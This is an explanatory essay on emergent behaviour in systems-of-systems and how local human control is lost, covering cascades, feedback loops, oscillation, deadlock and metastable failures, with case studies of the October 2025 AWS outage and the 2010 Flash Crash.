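# Emergent behaviour in systems-of-systems and the loss of local human control

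## Systems-of-systems, emergent behaviour and local control

A system-of-systems is a set of separately managed systems that each work on their own but together produce something none of them produces alone. The Internet is one example, in which separately owned networks carry each other's traffic. An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command posts is another. The members are called constituent systems, and they may include the people who operate them.

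Interactions among constituent systems can produce emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole of a kind not found in any part alone. This behaviour is often the reason for joining the systems, but sometimes it is a jam, a price collapse or an outage that nobody designed. The person on the spot, such as a driver, a trader or a battery commander, may then lose local control because they cannot see, understand or stop what is happening. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. Telephone networks suffered large collective failures decades ago, when human engineers were in charge of every exchange.

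### What makes a system-of-systems

Almost any machine is made of smaller systems, so the term "system-of-systems" is of little use if it covers a personal computer. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) therefore proposes two tests. Operational independence means that each component still does useful work for its own users if the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually run separately, under owners who acquire and manage them at least partly for their own purposes. A missile fails because its motor and sensor are of no use apart. An air-defence network passes if its radars and batteries can and do operate by themselves, but not if a single authority buys and runs everything and removes the redundancy that would let them work alone.

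Later writers usually list five characteristics, adding geographical distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour to the two kinds of independence. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, report that researchers have converged on requiring all five. Their example is a group of drones that belong to different city councils and gather over a flood zone. Each drone has its own missions, the drones are not physically connected, and the councils buy and retire drones as they please. Together the drones form a flock that splits and rejoins to cover the area, which no single drone can do.

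The sources disagree about whether a system-of-systems must be geographically dispersed. Maier (1998) rejects distance as a test, arguing that independently developed and commanded systems are still a system-of-systems when they are all on one warship, and that a centrally run system is still a single system when it covers hundreds of square miles. Maier's position is the stronger one for questions of control. Distance affects how quickly systems can communicate and how much information they can exchange, but nobody can command the whole because its members are independent. Independence also makes the whole change over time, since each owner upgrades or withdraws on their own schedule, so the set of members described in a safety analysis may have changed by the time anyone reads it.

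Maier also observes that a system-of-systems always costs more than a single system built for the same joint purpose, because independent parts duplicate each other's functions. People accept the extra cost when the separate uses are worth it, or when no single customer pays the whole bill. A system-of-systems may also arise partly by accident, and then quite possibly nobody ever had the job of asking how the parts would behave together.

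### Four types of central authority

Maier distinguished directed, collaborative and virtual systems-of-systems by how much power the centre has over the members. US defence engineers later added a fourth type, the acknowledged system-of-systems, between directed and collaborative.

In a directed system-of-systems, a central management builds and runs the whole for specific purposes. The members could work alone but normally follow central direction. For example, a city transport authority may run its metro, trams and buses from one control room. An acknowledged system-of-systems has agreed goals, a manager and some funding for the whole, but its members keep their own owners, budgets and aims, so changes need their consent. An example is a regional travel card scheme in which a joint office coordinates fares and connections among bus and rail companies it does not own.

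A collaborative system-of-systems has a central body that cannot compel the component systems to comply. E-mail and other Internet services, for example, depend on standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which cannot enforce them. The only enforcement comes from large network operators, who can refuse to carry the traffic of those who misbehave. A virtual system-of-systems lacks both a central authority and an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web.

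*Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* criticises the label "directed" for suggesting an authority that no real organisation has, since management always involves negotiation. It proposes classifying by governance instead: systems within one organisation, federations whose owners accept the binding decisions of a voluntary joint body, and coalitions that rely on informal cooperation. The objection to the word is fair, but both schemes depend on much the same practical question of whether anyone can make a constituent system act against its owner's interest for the sake of the whole. A designer can require this, within limits, in a directed system-of-systems, but it is unlikely to happen in a collaborative one.

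Maier argues that builders who mistake a collaborative system-of-systems for a directed one have less control than they believe and cannot rely on the cooperation they expect between organisations. Those who mistake a virtual system-of-systems for a collaborative one may see very unexpected behaviour, because new purposes can arise in it at any time.

Stronger central authority does not remove the problem either. A centrally commanded air defence can use a picture of the entire battle to pick the best weapon for each target, which scattered batteries cannot do, but it is vulnerable to information overload at the centre and to an attack on the command post. The Internet, with its distributed routing, and the more centralised telephone system have both had network-wide failures.

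### What counts as emergent

Under a strict engineering definition, a phenomenon of the whole is emergent exactly when it differs in kind from everything that the parts show in isolation. It differs in kind if explaining it takes concepts that have no place in a description of the isolated parts. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, because one truck on an empty road can stand still but cannot be a jam. The weight of a convoy of ten trucks is merely "resultant", because it is the sum of the ten trucks' weights and needs no new concept.

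This definition does not depend on what anybody knows or expects. Other definitions require emergent behaviour to be surprising. Cavalcante and colleagues hold that it is unexpected by definition, and they acknowledge the awkward consequence that the engineer of a system-of-systems has to expect unexpected behaviour and design for it.

Another drawback of the surprise test is that a behaviour stops being emergent once people understand it. In a deadlock, for example, two programs each wait forever for something that the other holds. Deadlock baffled people when computers first ran several programs at once, but computer scientists explained it fully around 1970, and students now learn how to prevent it. It is therefore no longer emergent by the surprise test, though it has always been emergent by the test of kind, because a program running alone cannot be in deadlock.

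Cavalcante and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that knowing how every individual drone behaves is not enough to deduce the flock's behaviour. This is true when drones are studied one at a time, but a simulation that includes how each drone steers in response to its neighbours can produce a flock. Emergent behaviour may therefore be explainable and sometimes predictable.

The test of kind still depends partly on the observer, because an analyst must decide what the parts are and which concepts describe them in isolation. This choice matters little in plain cases such as a jam or a deadlock. A bigger limitation is that the definition covers the services people build systems-of-systems to provide as well as the accidents, so calling a behaviour "emergent" does not mean it is a problem. That depends on two further distinctions: whether the behaviour helps or harms, and whether the designers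 expected it.

| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The normal aim of design: drones from several councils form a flock over a flood | A known hazard, which design rules can prevent or soften: deadlock |
| **Unexpected** | A welcome surprise: the Web, planned for scientific data, becomes a place of trade | The dangerous case: nobody has looked for the behaviour, and no specific defence exists |

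In this grid, surprise depends on what the designers know, which can change. Once designers learn about a hazard, it moves from the unexpected row to the expected one, as deadlock did. They can shrink the dangerous quadrant but cannot be sure of emptying it, because they build with older and bought-in components whose inner workings they do not know, and because systems also influence each other through hidden channels that neither the sender nor the designer is aware of.

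The grid does not show who has control. Commuters expect the rush-hour jam but still get stuck in it. Even beneficial behaviour can constrain individuals. For example, a steady flow at 80 km/h may get everyone home sooner, but it also prevents a driver who would prefer 100 from going faster.

### Five conditions of local control

According to *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), a person controls a situation only when their influence is strong enough to keep it in the region they prefer. Local control is this kind of control over one part or one place. It works as a loop in which the person looks, interprets, chooses, acts, and looks again at the result.

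In a warehouse, one firm's robots might fetch shelves while another firm's robots load trucks. When a shelf robot stops in an aisle, the shift supervisor has local control if five conditions hold.

1. She can observe what is happening. A dashboard that lists the robot as "active" while it stands still breaks the loop at the start.
2. She can understand it. The camera shows a stationary robot, but perhaps not that it is waiting for a loader which is itself waiting for the shelf.
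3. She can decide in time. If the queue will block the loading dock in forty seconds and a diagnosis takes two minutes, even the right decision comes too late.
4. She can act effectively. Her stop button may work perfectly and be useless against a robot that has already stopped.
5. She has the authority to act. The loader belongs to the other firm, whose contract may forbid her to move it.

The loop breaks if any one condition is missing, and the remedy depends on which one it is. A better display, for example, helps with observation but does not change the contract.

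The first four conditions resemble older models of control, such as the cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action that the former fighter pilot John Boyd devised for combat. Authority comes from organisations, and it matters more in a system-of-systems than in a single machine because the effective remedy often lies inside someone else's system. Flemisch and colleagues likewise treat ability, autonomy and authority as preconditions, and conclude that only people who have enough of all three should have to answer for the outcome. When an organisation holds people accountable without giving them the means of control, they end up in what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a machine they could not really control.

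### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a broader account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They observe that much of the writing about losing control to AI never says what control is, and they define it as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery.

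They name four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. There must be a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The means of control must have enough capacity to counter any disturbances from the environment, a requirement they take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The goals of the people and subsystems involved must be sufficiently in line with the higher goal.

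Most of the five conditions of local control fit into this scheme. Observing is sensing, and understanding is part of decision-making. Timeliness and effective action are matters of capacity. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however strong the heater is. Authority has no heading, and its closest match is the distinction between what a system can do and what it will do under its constraints. A supervisor whose contract forbids her to use a working override has the capacity to intervene only in the first sense.

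Local control differs from control at higher levels mainly in its goals. A truck driver whose employer sets the route and schedule has local control of the truck without having chosen where it goes. The employer doesn't drive the truck but controls the deliveries through routes, constraints and bonuses. Chin and colleagues use this case to show that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Formally, let *g* be a goal and *s* a system of means, and let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is plausible and *s* will reliably achieve it. A person controls *g* if they have some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". The same person may control *g* but not another goal *h*, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. Disruption alone can cause a loss of control, without anyone or anything gaining it.

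Some social theorists doubt that control of this kind exists. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that an outsider can perturb a political system or a public debate but not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these sceptics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are very close to control in the wide sense. The reply has force, but it relies on a definition that counts a great deal as control. The definition also sets no threshold for "plausible" or "reliable", so two people may disagree about whether anyone lost control in the same events. The five conditions are narrower and easier to apply, since an investigator can check each one against the record of an incident.

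### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It is the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the point that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on contributes to the outcome without controlling it.

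They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if circumstances were different. For example, an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies gave good results, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that selected targets using a similar coincidental correlation would fail to track its commander's reasons, however accurate it was.

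The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position both to understand its capabilities and effects and to recognise that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one person meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

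Neither condition requires the controlling human to be the operator; it may be a designer, a legislator or a distant commander. Road planners can help keep a self-driving vehicle under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane, so that it never meets the cyclists it cannot handle. A passenger in that vehicle might still have no local control. The reverse also happens. Every operator in a system-of-systems may have full local control of one machine while the behaviour of the whole cannot be traced to anyone, because each firm understands only its own product.

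Even if distant people can exercise meaningful control, the person on the spot still matters because control in advance has limits. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish direct control, where someone watches and corrects in the present, from indirect control through rules, training and software that people prepared earlier. As the time gap and the complexity grow, the results of indirect control become less predictable, until most of the people concerned would no longer call it control. Unexpected emergent behaviour is hard to control indirectly because nobody can write a rule for a situation that nobody foresaw. Control then depends on what the people present can still see, understand and change.

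### Control of every part without control of the whole

Suppose a line of cars travels at 100 km/h on a single-lane road. The first driver brakes lightly, to 95 km/h. Each driver behind reacts a little late and has to slow to 5 km/h less than the car in front. The second car drops to 90, the third to 85, and the twentieth stops.

Up to this point every driver has had local control of their own car. Each saw the brake lights, knew what they meant, and braked in time, with working brakes and the right to use them. Yet nobody decided to stop the traffic, and nobody could have prevented the stoppage, because no driver sees the whole line or controls the other drivers' brakes.

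The jam then limits the speed of the drivers who created it, a circular influence called a causal loop. The thirtieth driver reaches the standing queue wanting to travel at 100, but can no longer act effectively, since accelerating would only cause a collision. The driver also cannot understand what happened, because the cause lies many cars ahead and whoever braked first has long since driven on. None of the thirty cars is faulty, so inspecting them one by one would not explain the jam.

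## How interactions produce behaviour that no component was given

The line of braking cars involved both a cascade, in which the slowing passed from car to car, and a causal loop. Engineers recognise several other mechanisms, and serious failures often involve more than one.

Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) contains an early catalogue of emergent misbehaviour in software. Its categories include thrashing (machines are busy but get little useful work done), unwanted synchronisation, unwanted oscillation, deadlock and livelock. Most of the examples come from operating systems and networks. Rushby points out in *Emergent Misbehavior* that they mostly involve lost performance or fairness, with few outright failures.

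One of Mogul's examples is Ethernet capture. Computers on early Ethernet networks shared a cable, and when two transmitted at once, both had to wait a random time and try again. A computer that had just succeeded went back to short waits, while the other's waits grew longer with every collision. The first computer could therefore keep the cable to itself for long stretches, although both followed the same rule and each would have passed a test alone.

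In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student responses to Mogul's paper, Gomez (2009) objects that whoever writes software generally has a view of the whole, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building a buggy system. This objection is fair for a program with one author but weaker for a system-of-systems, because nobody wrote the whole and each owner can test only their own part.

### Causal loops

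A causal loop needs parts that change a shared condition by reacting to it. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson (2020), in *Emergence in cyber-physical systems*, give the example of navigation apps. When a main road closes, the app sends its users down a narrow side road, which they quickly fill. Their phones report the slow traffic to the shared map, and the app sends the next drivers down another narrow road, which also fills. The result is often much worse than if everyone had queued on the main road. Prices and traders influence each other in a similar loop, which is part of many explanations of the Flash Crash of May 2010.

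Many feedback loops are useful. A thermostat responds to cold by turning on the heating, which removes the reason for responding. A loop is dangerous when the reaction adds to the problem that triggered it, and the sign of such a loop is that the problem and the attempts to correct it grow together. A driver stuck in a jam on a side road doesn't know that the navigation app is giving hundreds of other people the same advice, and so lacks the understanding that local control requires.

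### Cascades

In a cascade, a failure or change of state in one part puts demands on other parts, causing some of them to change state too. When a few nodes of a power grid fail, for example, others take over their load, become overloaded and fail in turn. A cascade can be recognised by the order of its failures, which spread along the connections between parts, with each failure after the first caused by an earlier one.

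Retries can multiply demand on a service that is already failing. Suppose an app calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to three attempts when a call fails. If the database stops answering, the payment service tries it three times for every request. The booking service sends three requests to the payment service, which makes nine attempts on the database, and the app sends three requests to the booking service, which makes 27 instead of one. Three attempts is a modest setting, and no team chose to send 27 calls to a database when it was least able to answer. The database's operator can see the extra calls but cannot change the retry settings of the callers, which may belong to other firms.

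The expected size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure triggers on average. Call this number *R*. The first failure triggers *R* others, each of those triggers *R* more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

This gives 2 failures at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. At *R* = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and a cascade can continue until no parts are left to fail.

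Raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expected damage by ten, but operators would struggle to notice the change from experience. If follow-on failures are independent chance events (a Poisson distribution), 41% of initial failures trigger nothing at *R* = 0.9, and 37% at *R* = 0.99. Operators could not tell from a few dozen harmless incidents which of the two systems they have. *R* can also rise during a cascade, since every failed part leaves more load for the rest. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson write that self-adjusting systems keep compensating until the last moment, so people who do not know where to look get no warning.

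### Delay and oscillation

A system can oscillate when a correction arrives late or is too large, as when someone turns a shower tap a second time before the hot water arrives. Two controllers that would each be stable alone can also oscillate when they interact.

In *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012), the computer scientist Bryan Ford imagines a company that runs its application on another firm's servers. Once a minute, the company's load balancer moves work away from slow servers. The other firm separately runs a power optimiser, which speeds up busy servers and slows down quiet ones. When a server becomes busy, the load balancer takes work away from it and the optimiser speeds it up. A minute later the server looks underused, so the load balancer sends work back while the optimiser slows the server down.

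A simplified calculation shows why this can go on indefinitely. Let *x* be the excess load on the server, and suppose that either controller alone would remove exactly *x*. If both measure *x* and each removes it, the result is *x* − *x* − *x* = −*x*, so the server is as far below its target as it was above it. The next pair of corrections brings the excess back to *x*. The swings would shrink if the two corrections added up to less than 2*x*, and grow if they added up to more.

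Oscillation appears as a quantity that keeps crossing its target at regular intervals. Each controller's log looks faultless because every correction in it was in the right direction. The operators of the two systems therefore have little reason to suspect their own equipment, and neither can see the other's.

### Unwanted synchronisation

Parts can synchronise only if they repeat an action and influence each other's timing, though the influence is often weak. Internet routers are the standard example. Routers send each other updates at regular intervals, which are out of step at first. In some designs, a router restarted its timer only after processing the messages that had just come in. Two routers that happened to send at nearly the same moment therefore also finished processing at nearly the same moment, and stayed together from then on. More routers joined the group over time, until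 large numbers sent their updates in one burst.

People can also produce collective behaviour that none of them intended. When London's Millennium Footbridge opened in 2000, it swayed slightly sideways under the crowd. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into step with the bridge and made it sway more.

Average rates do not reveal when components have synchronised. If 1,000 devices each contact a server once a minute at scattered times, the server receives about 17 calls a second. If they all call in the same second, it receives 1,000 calls in that second, although the number of calls per minute is unchanged. Regular bursts of events that should be independent are therefore a sign of synchronisation. Designers can often prevent it easily by adding a random amount of time to each timer.

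### Deadlock

Programs that wait for each other stay deadlocked only if nothing can make them give up what they hold. One booking program might reserve the customer's money and then the seat, while another reserves the seat and then the money. Thousands of bookings may go through before the two programs overlap with each holding what the other needs, and then both stop permanently. In a deadlock, everything involved halts, no part reports a fault, and each part waits for the next in a circle. In a livelock, the parts keep moving but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction.

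Programmers have known for decades that they can reliably prevent deadlock by having every participant pick up shared resources in the same fixed order, or by having one participant pick them up in the reverse order from the others. AI agents do not necessarily use either method. *DPBench* (2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers puzzle, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and each needs two forks to eat. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six models tested never deadlocked. When they acted simultaneously, groups of five deadlocked in 90% of runs and groups of ten in 10%. Larger groups may do better because a deadlock requires everyone to be holding one fork at the same moment. Letting the agents exchange a single round of messages before they acted made no statistically significant difference.

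### Hidden channels

All these mechanisms are harder to find when the parts influence each other through hidden channels, many of which are in the physical environment. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes an incident that began when the air conditioning failed in a data centre. A processor overheated, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it. The load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which made it overheat again. The two components exchanged no messages about this but affected each other through temperature, which designers rarely include in their models of software.

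Systems may also interact through the electricity supply. According to *Rented Oscillations* (2026), data centres shared by many customers may draw power in waves even in normal operation, and interactions with the controllers of grid equipment can amplify these waves. A grid planner who assesses a data centre only by its installed capacity would miss this risk, because it depends on how the customers' computing jobs behave over time.

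A hidden channel can also run through ordinary messages, when they carry information that their designers did not intend. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a case at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular "heartbeat" message, and the manager treated a missing heartbeat as a crash. After some servers crashed, the others became so overloaded that they missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but sleeping was quick and waking was slow, so for a while even fewer servers were active. The replacements were then overloaded as well and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered.

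Here the message was missing because a server was busy, but the manager's rules treated a missing message only as a sign that the server was dead. The cause was not apparent in the code of either the servers or the manager. The usual sign of hidden channels is a correlation between systems that are unrelated in the design.

### Metastable failure

Fixing what triggered a failure may not end it. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a causal loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Commenting on the paper, the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) describes such systems as "down but up", meaning that the machines are running but do almost no useful work.

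Farahbakhsh and colleagues built a small model of a retry storm. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, and customers send 30 new ones. Customers resend each unanswered request every four steps until they get an answer. The server catches up after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the backlog grows without limit, even though customers are again sending only 30 new requests per step.

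The server can handle 5 extra requests per step. Each unanswered request is retried every four steps, so a standing backlog of 20 produces 5 retries per step and uses all the spare capacity. Above 20, retries and new requests together exceed the server's capacity. The server also uses some of its capacity to process retries of requests it has already answered, so customers wait longer and more requests time out.

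Each part of this model works properly on its own. The server clears its queue as long as fewer than 35 items arrive per step, and the retrying program clears its list as long as answers arrive faster than new requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a "metastable fault" as a circle of such parts in which each can take an action that pushes the next one further from its good state, or at least fails to bring it closer. They prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a metastable failure requires such a circle. The circle does not guarantee a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the parts act. In the retry storm, the failure disappears if the server handles new requests before retries, or if the waits between retries keep getting longer.

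This definition improves on earlier ones, which treated metastable failure as a kind of overload and so excluded cases like the oscillating servers. Its weakness is that the analyst has to know which parts influence each other. For example, a model that leaves out temperature will not include the feedback loop that depends on it.

Recovering from metastable failure is harder than avoiding it. Charapko (2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. If a spike pushes the system into metastable failure, it does not recover when demand returns to 750. The operators have to cut demand below 500, which means turning away customers the system could normally serve easily.

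*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. A cache of recent answers can handle 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle. Operators accept this risk because doing so saves money.

Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by searching hundreds of public incident reports and adding one case from inside Twitter. These include at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to shed load directly, for instance by refusing requests. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Metastable failures therefore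 account for a substantial share of the worst outages, but these numbers do not show how common they are overall, because companies mainly publish reports on severe incidents and many reports were too vague to classify with confidence.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began in its Northern Virginia region and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the causes in detail.

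The outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Other programs find it through DNS, the Internet's system for turning names into addresses. A program called the Planner regularly drew up lists of addresses, called plans. AWS ran three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, to put the plans into effect, so that the failure of one copy would not matter. The race was between two of these copies.

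1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them and started a clean-up routine that deletes very old plans.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been right at the time but was now out of date.
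4. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force.

This removed every address for the regional service and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025), a write-up of a later talk by a DynamoDB engineer, describes a race among three Enactors, so the summary may simplify the sequence. Either way, the race was possible because the system ran extra Enactors in case one failed.

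Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes. They also had to repair some of their internal tools, which the outage had disabled, and they restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m. The outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, almost twelve of them after that.

The next problem was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program keeps a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. Once DynamoDB was back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a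 metastable failure because the loop continued after the trigger had gone.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 and restarted selected machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

The recovery then caused more failures. New virtual computers started before receiving their network settings, which were stuck in another backlog. Health checks on the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, therefore alternated between failing and passing, so healthy equipment repeatedly went out of service and came back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

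Gomez's objection applies to the race between the Enactors, which was a bug that AWS promised to fix before turning that automation back on. The lease collapse is harder to call a bug. Renewing an expired lease and retrying after a timeout are both sensible, and they became harmful only when a very large number of servers needed new leases at once.

AWS also owned most of the parts involved, an advantage that many systems-of-systems lack. Its engineers could limit requests, restart machines and disable safeguards without asking another organisation. Customers had far less control. Those with copies of their data in other regions could use them, but the rest mostly had to wait.

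### Emergence and common-cause failure

Many parts can also fail together without interacting. If a hundred warehouse robots run software that cannot handle 29 February, they will all stop at midnight, even if they are in a hundred separate buildings. This is a common-cause failure. To distinguish it from a failure caused by interaction, an investigator can ask whether each part would still have failed if it had been alone and exposed to the same cause. Each robot would still have stopped, but a program deadlocked with another would not have.

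Slowing communication between the parts may stop a cascade but will not fix a shared defect. So when a fleet of robotaxis stops all at once, as in the Wuhan stoppage, investigators should first establish whether the cars affected one another or all depended on something that failed.

Real incidents often involve both common-cause and emergent failures. In the AWS outage, the services that lost contact with DynamoDB at 11:48 p.m. failed from a common cause, the missing addresses, while the lease collapse that followed was emergent. Redshift, a data-analysis service, relied on a login function in Virginia to look up user groups, so some customers in every AWS region could not run queries for about an hour and a half. *Icebergs in the Clouds* warned in 2012 that such hidden dependencies would cause correlated failures. For example, a customer who rents storage from two companies for safety may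 not know that both rely on the same third company.

Identical software makes common-cause failure more likely because every copy has the same defects. If ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail that day is one in 10²⁰. If they share a defect that one event can trigger in all of them, the chance may be close to 1%.

Identical software also encourages harmful interaction. Machines with the same timers are easier to synchronise, and agents that follow the same rule may all reach for the same fork. Suppose that 10,000 devices each raise or lower their electricity use by one kilowatt. If they decide independently and at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 100 kilowatts, the square root of 10,000. If they all follow the same rule and react to the same price, the total changes by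 10,000 kilowatts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI trading agents herd and make an electricity market volatile. The scenario is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any large group of devices with the same rule and the same input.

Using different software in each system would reduce the risk of shared defects, but it is expensive and does not prevent emergent failures. Ford's load balancer and power optimiser were different programs from different firms, and they oscillated because neither firm had designed its program to work with the other's. Random timers cost less and protect against synchronisation even when every machine runs the same code, but they do not protect against a defect that all the machines share.

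## Markets in which machines interact faster than people can act

People can lose control simply because machines react to each other faster than anyone can decide what to do. Financial markets provide unusually good evidence of this, because trading firms compete on speed and exchanges record prices in great detail. A market is also a system-of-systems without a central controller. Each firm runs its own programs for its own profit, and prices result from all their trades.

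### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Dow Jones index fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes these findings at length.

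The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. They were already nervous that day. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes bad economic news from Europe and sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its automated program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

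This rule tied the fund's selling to how much everyone else traded. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if 60,000 changed hands, it would try to sell 5,400. But high volume does not always mean that many people want to buy, because two firms passing the same contracts back and forth also add to the volume, though neither wants to keep them.

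The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold most positions only briefly. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the falling E-minis while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Shortly before 2:45:28 they quickly sold about 2,000 of these, and prices fell considerably further. The regulators compared this rapid reselling to a game of hot potato.

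By then the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, because a chain of automatic sell orders could have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, but not trade. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

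Many individual shares kept falling. Some investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a certain level, and there were now few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 values. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the fall.

### The dispute over the cause

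In the regulators' account, the fund's sell order set off the crash and high-frequency trading made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. They examined every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. For the three days before the crash, they measured second by second how these traders' holdings moved with prices, then checked whether the relationship changed as prices fell. They found no clear change among the high-frequency traders but did find one among the slower intermediaries, whom they call market makers.

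If this is right, the crash did not require any fast trader to malfunction or panic. The programs took small positions and soon passed them on, as they did on ordinary days. But this time longer-term investors were trying to sell about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy, and the two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

However, the study is not independent support for the regulators' account. The regulators based part of that account on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

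Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed the crash on floods of price quotes and delays in the data feeds that traders relied on. It argued that the fund's program sold only to buyers who came to it, and did most of its selling after prices had reached their lowest point. The regulators' figures partly support the second claim, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. But the fund had already sold about 35,000 during the fall, which is a very large number. Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available rather than wait for a buyer.

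Manipulation may also have contributed. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, including charges of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. According to the doc.surf encyclopaedia article *2010 flash crash*, his orders amounted to bets of about $200 million that the market would fall, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Such orders could make other traders' programs more likely to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected spoofing directly, because their data contain only completed trades and a spoofer tries to cancel before a trade happens.

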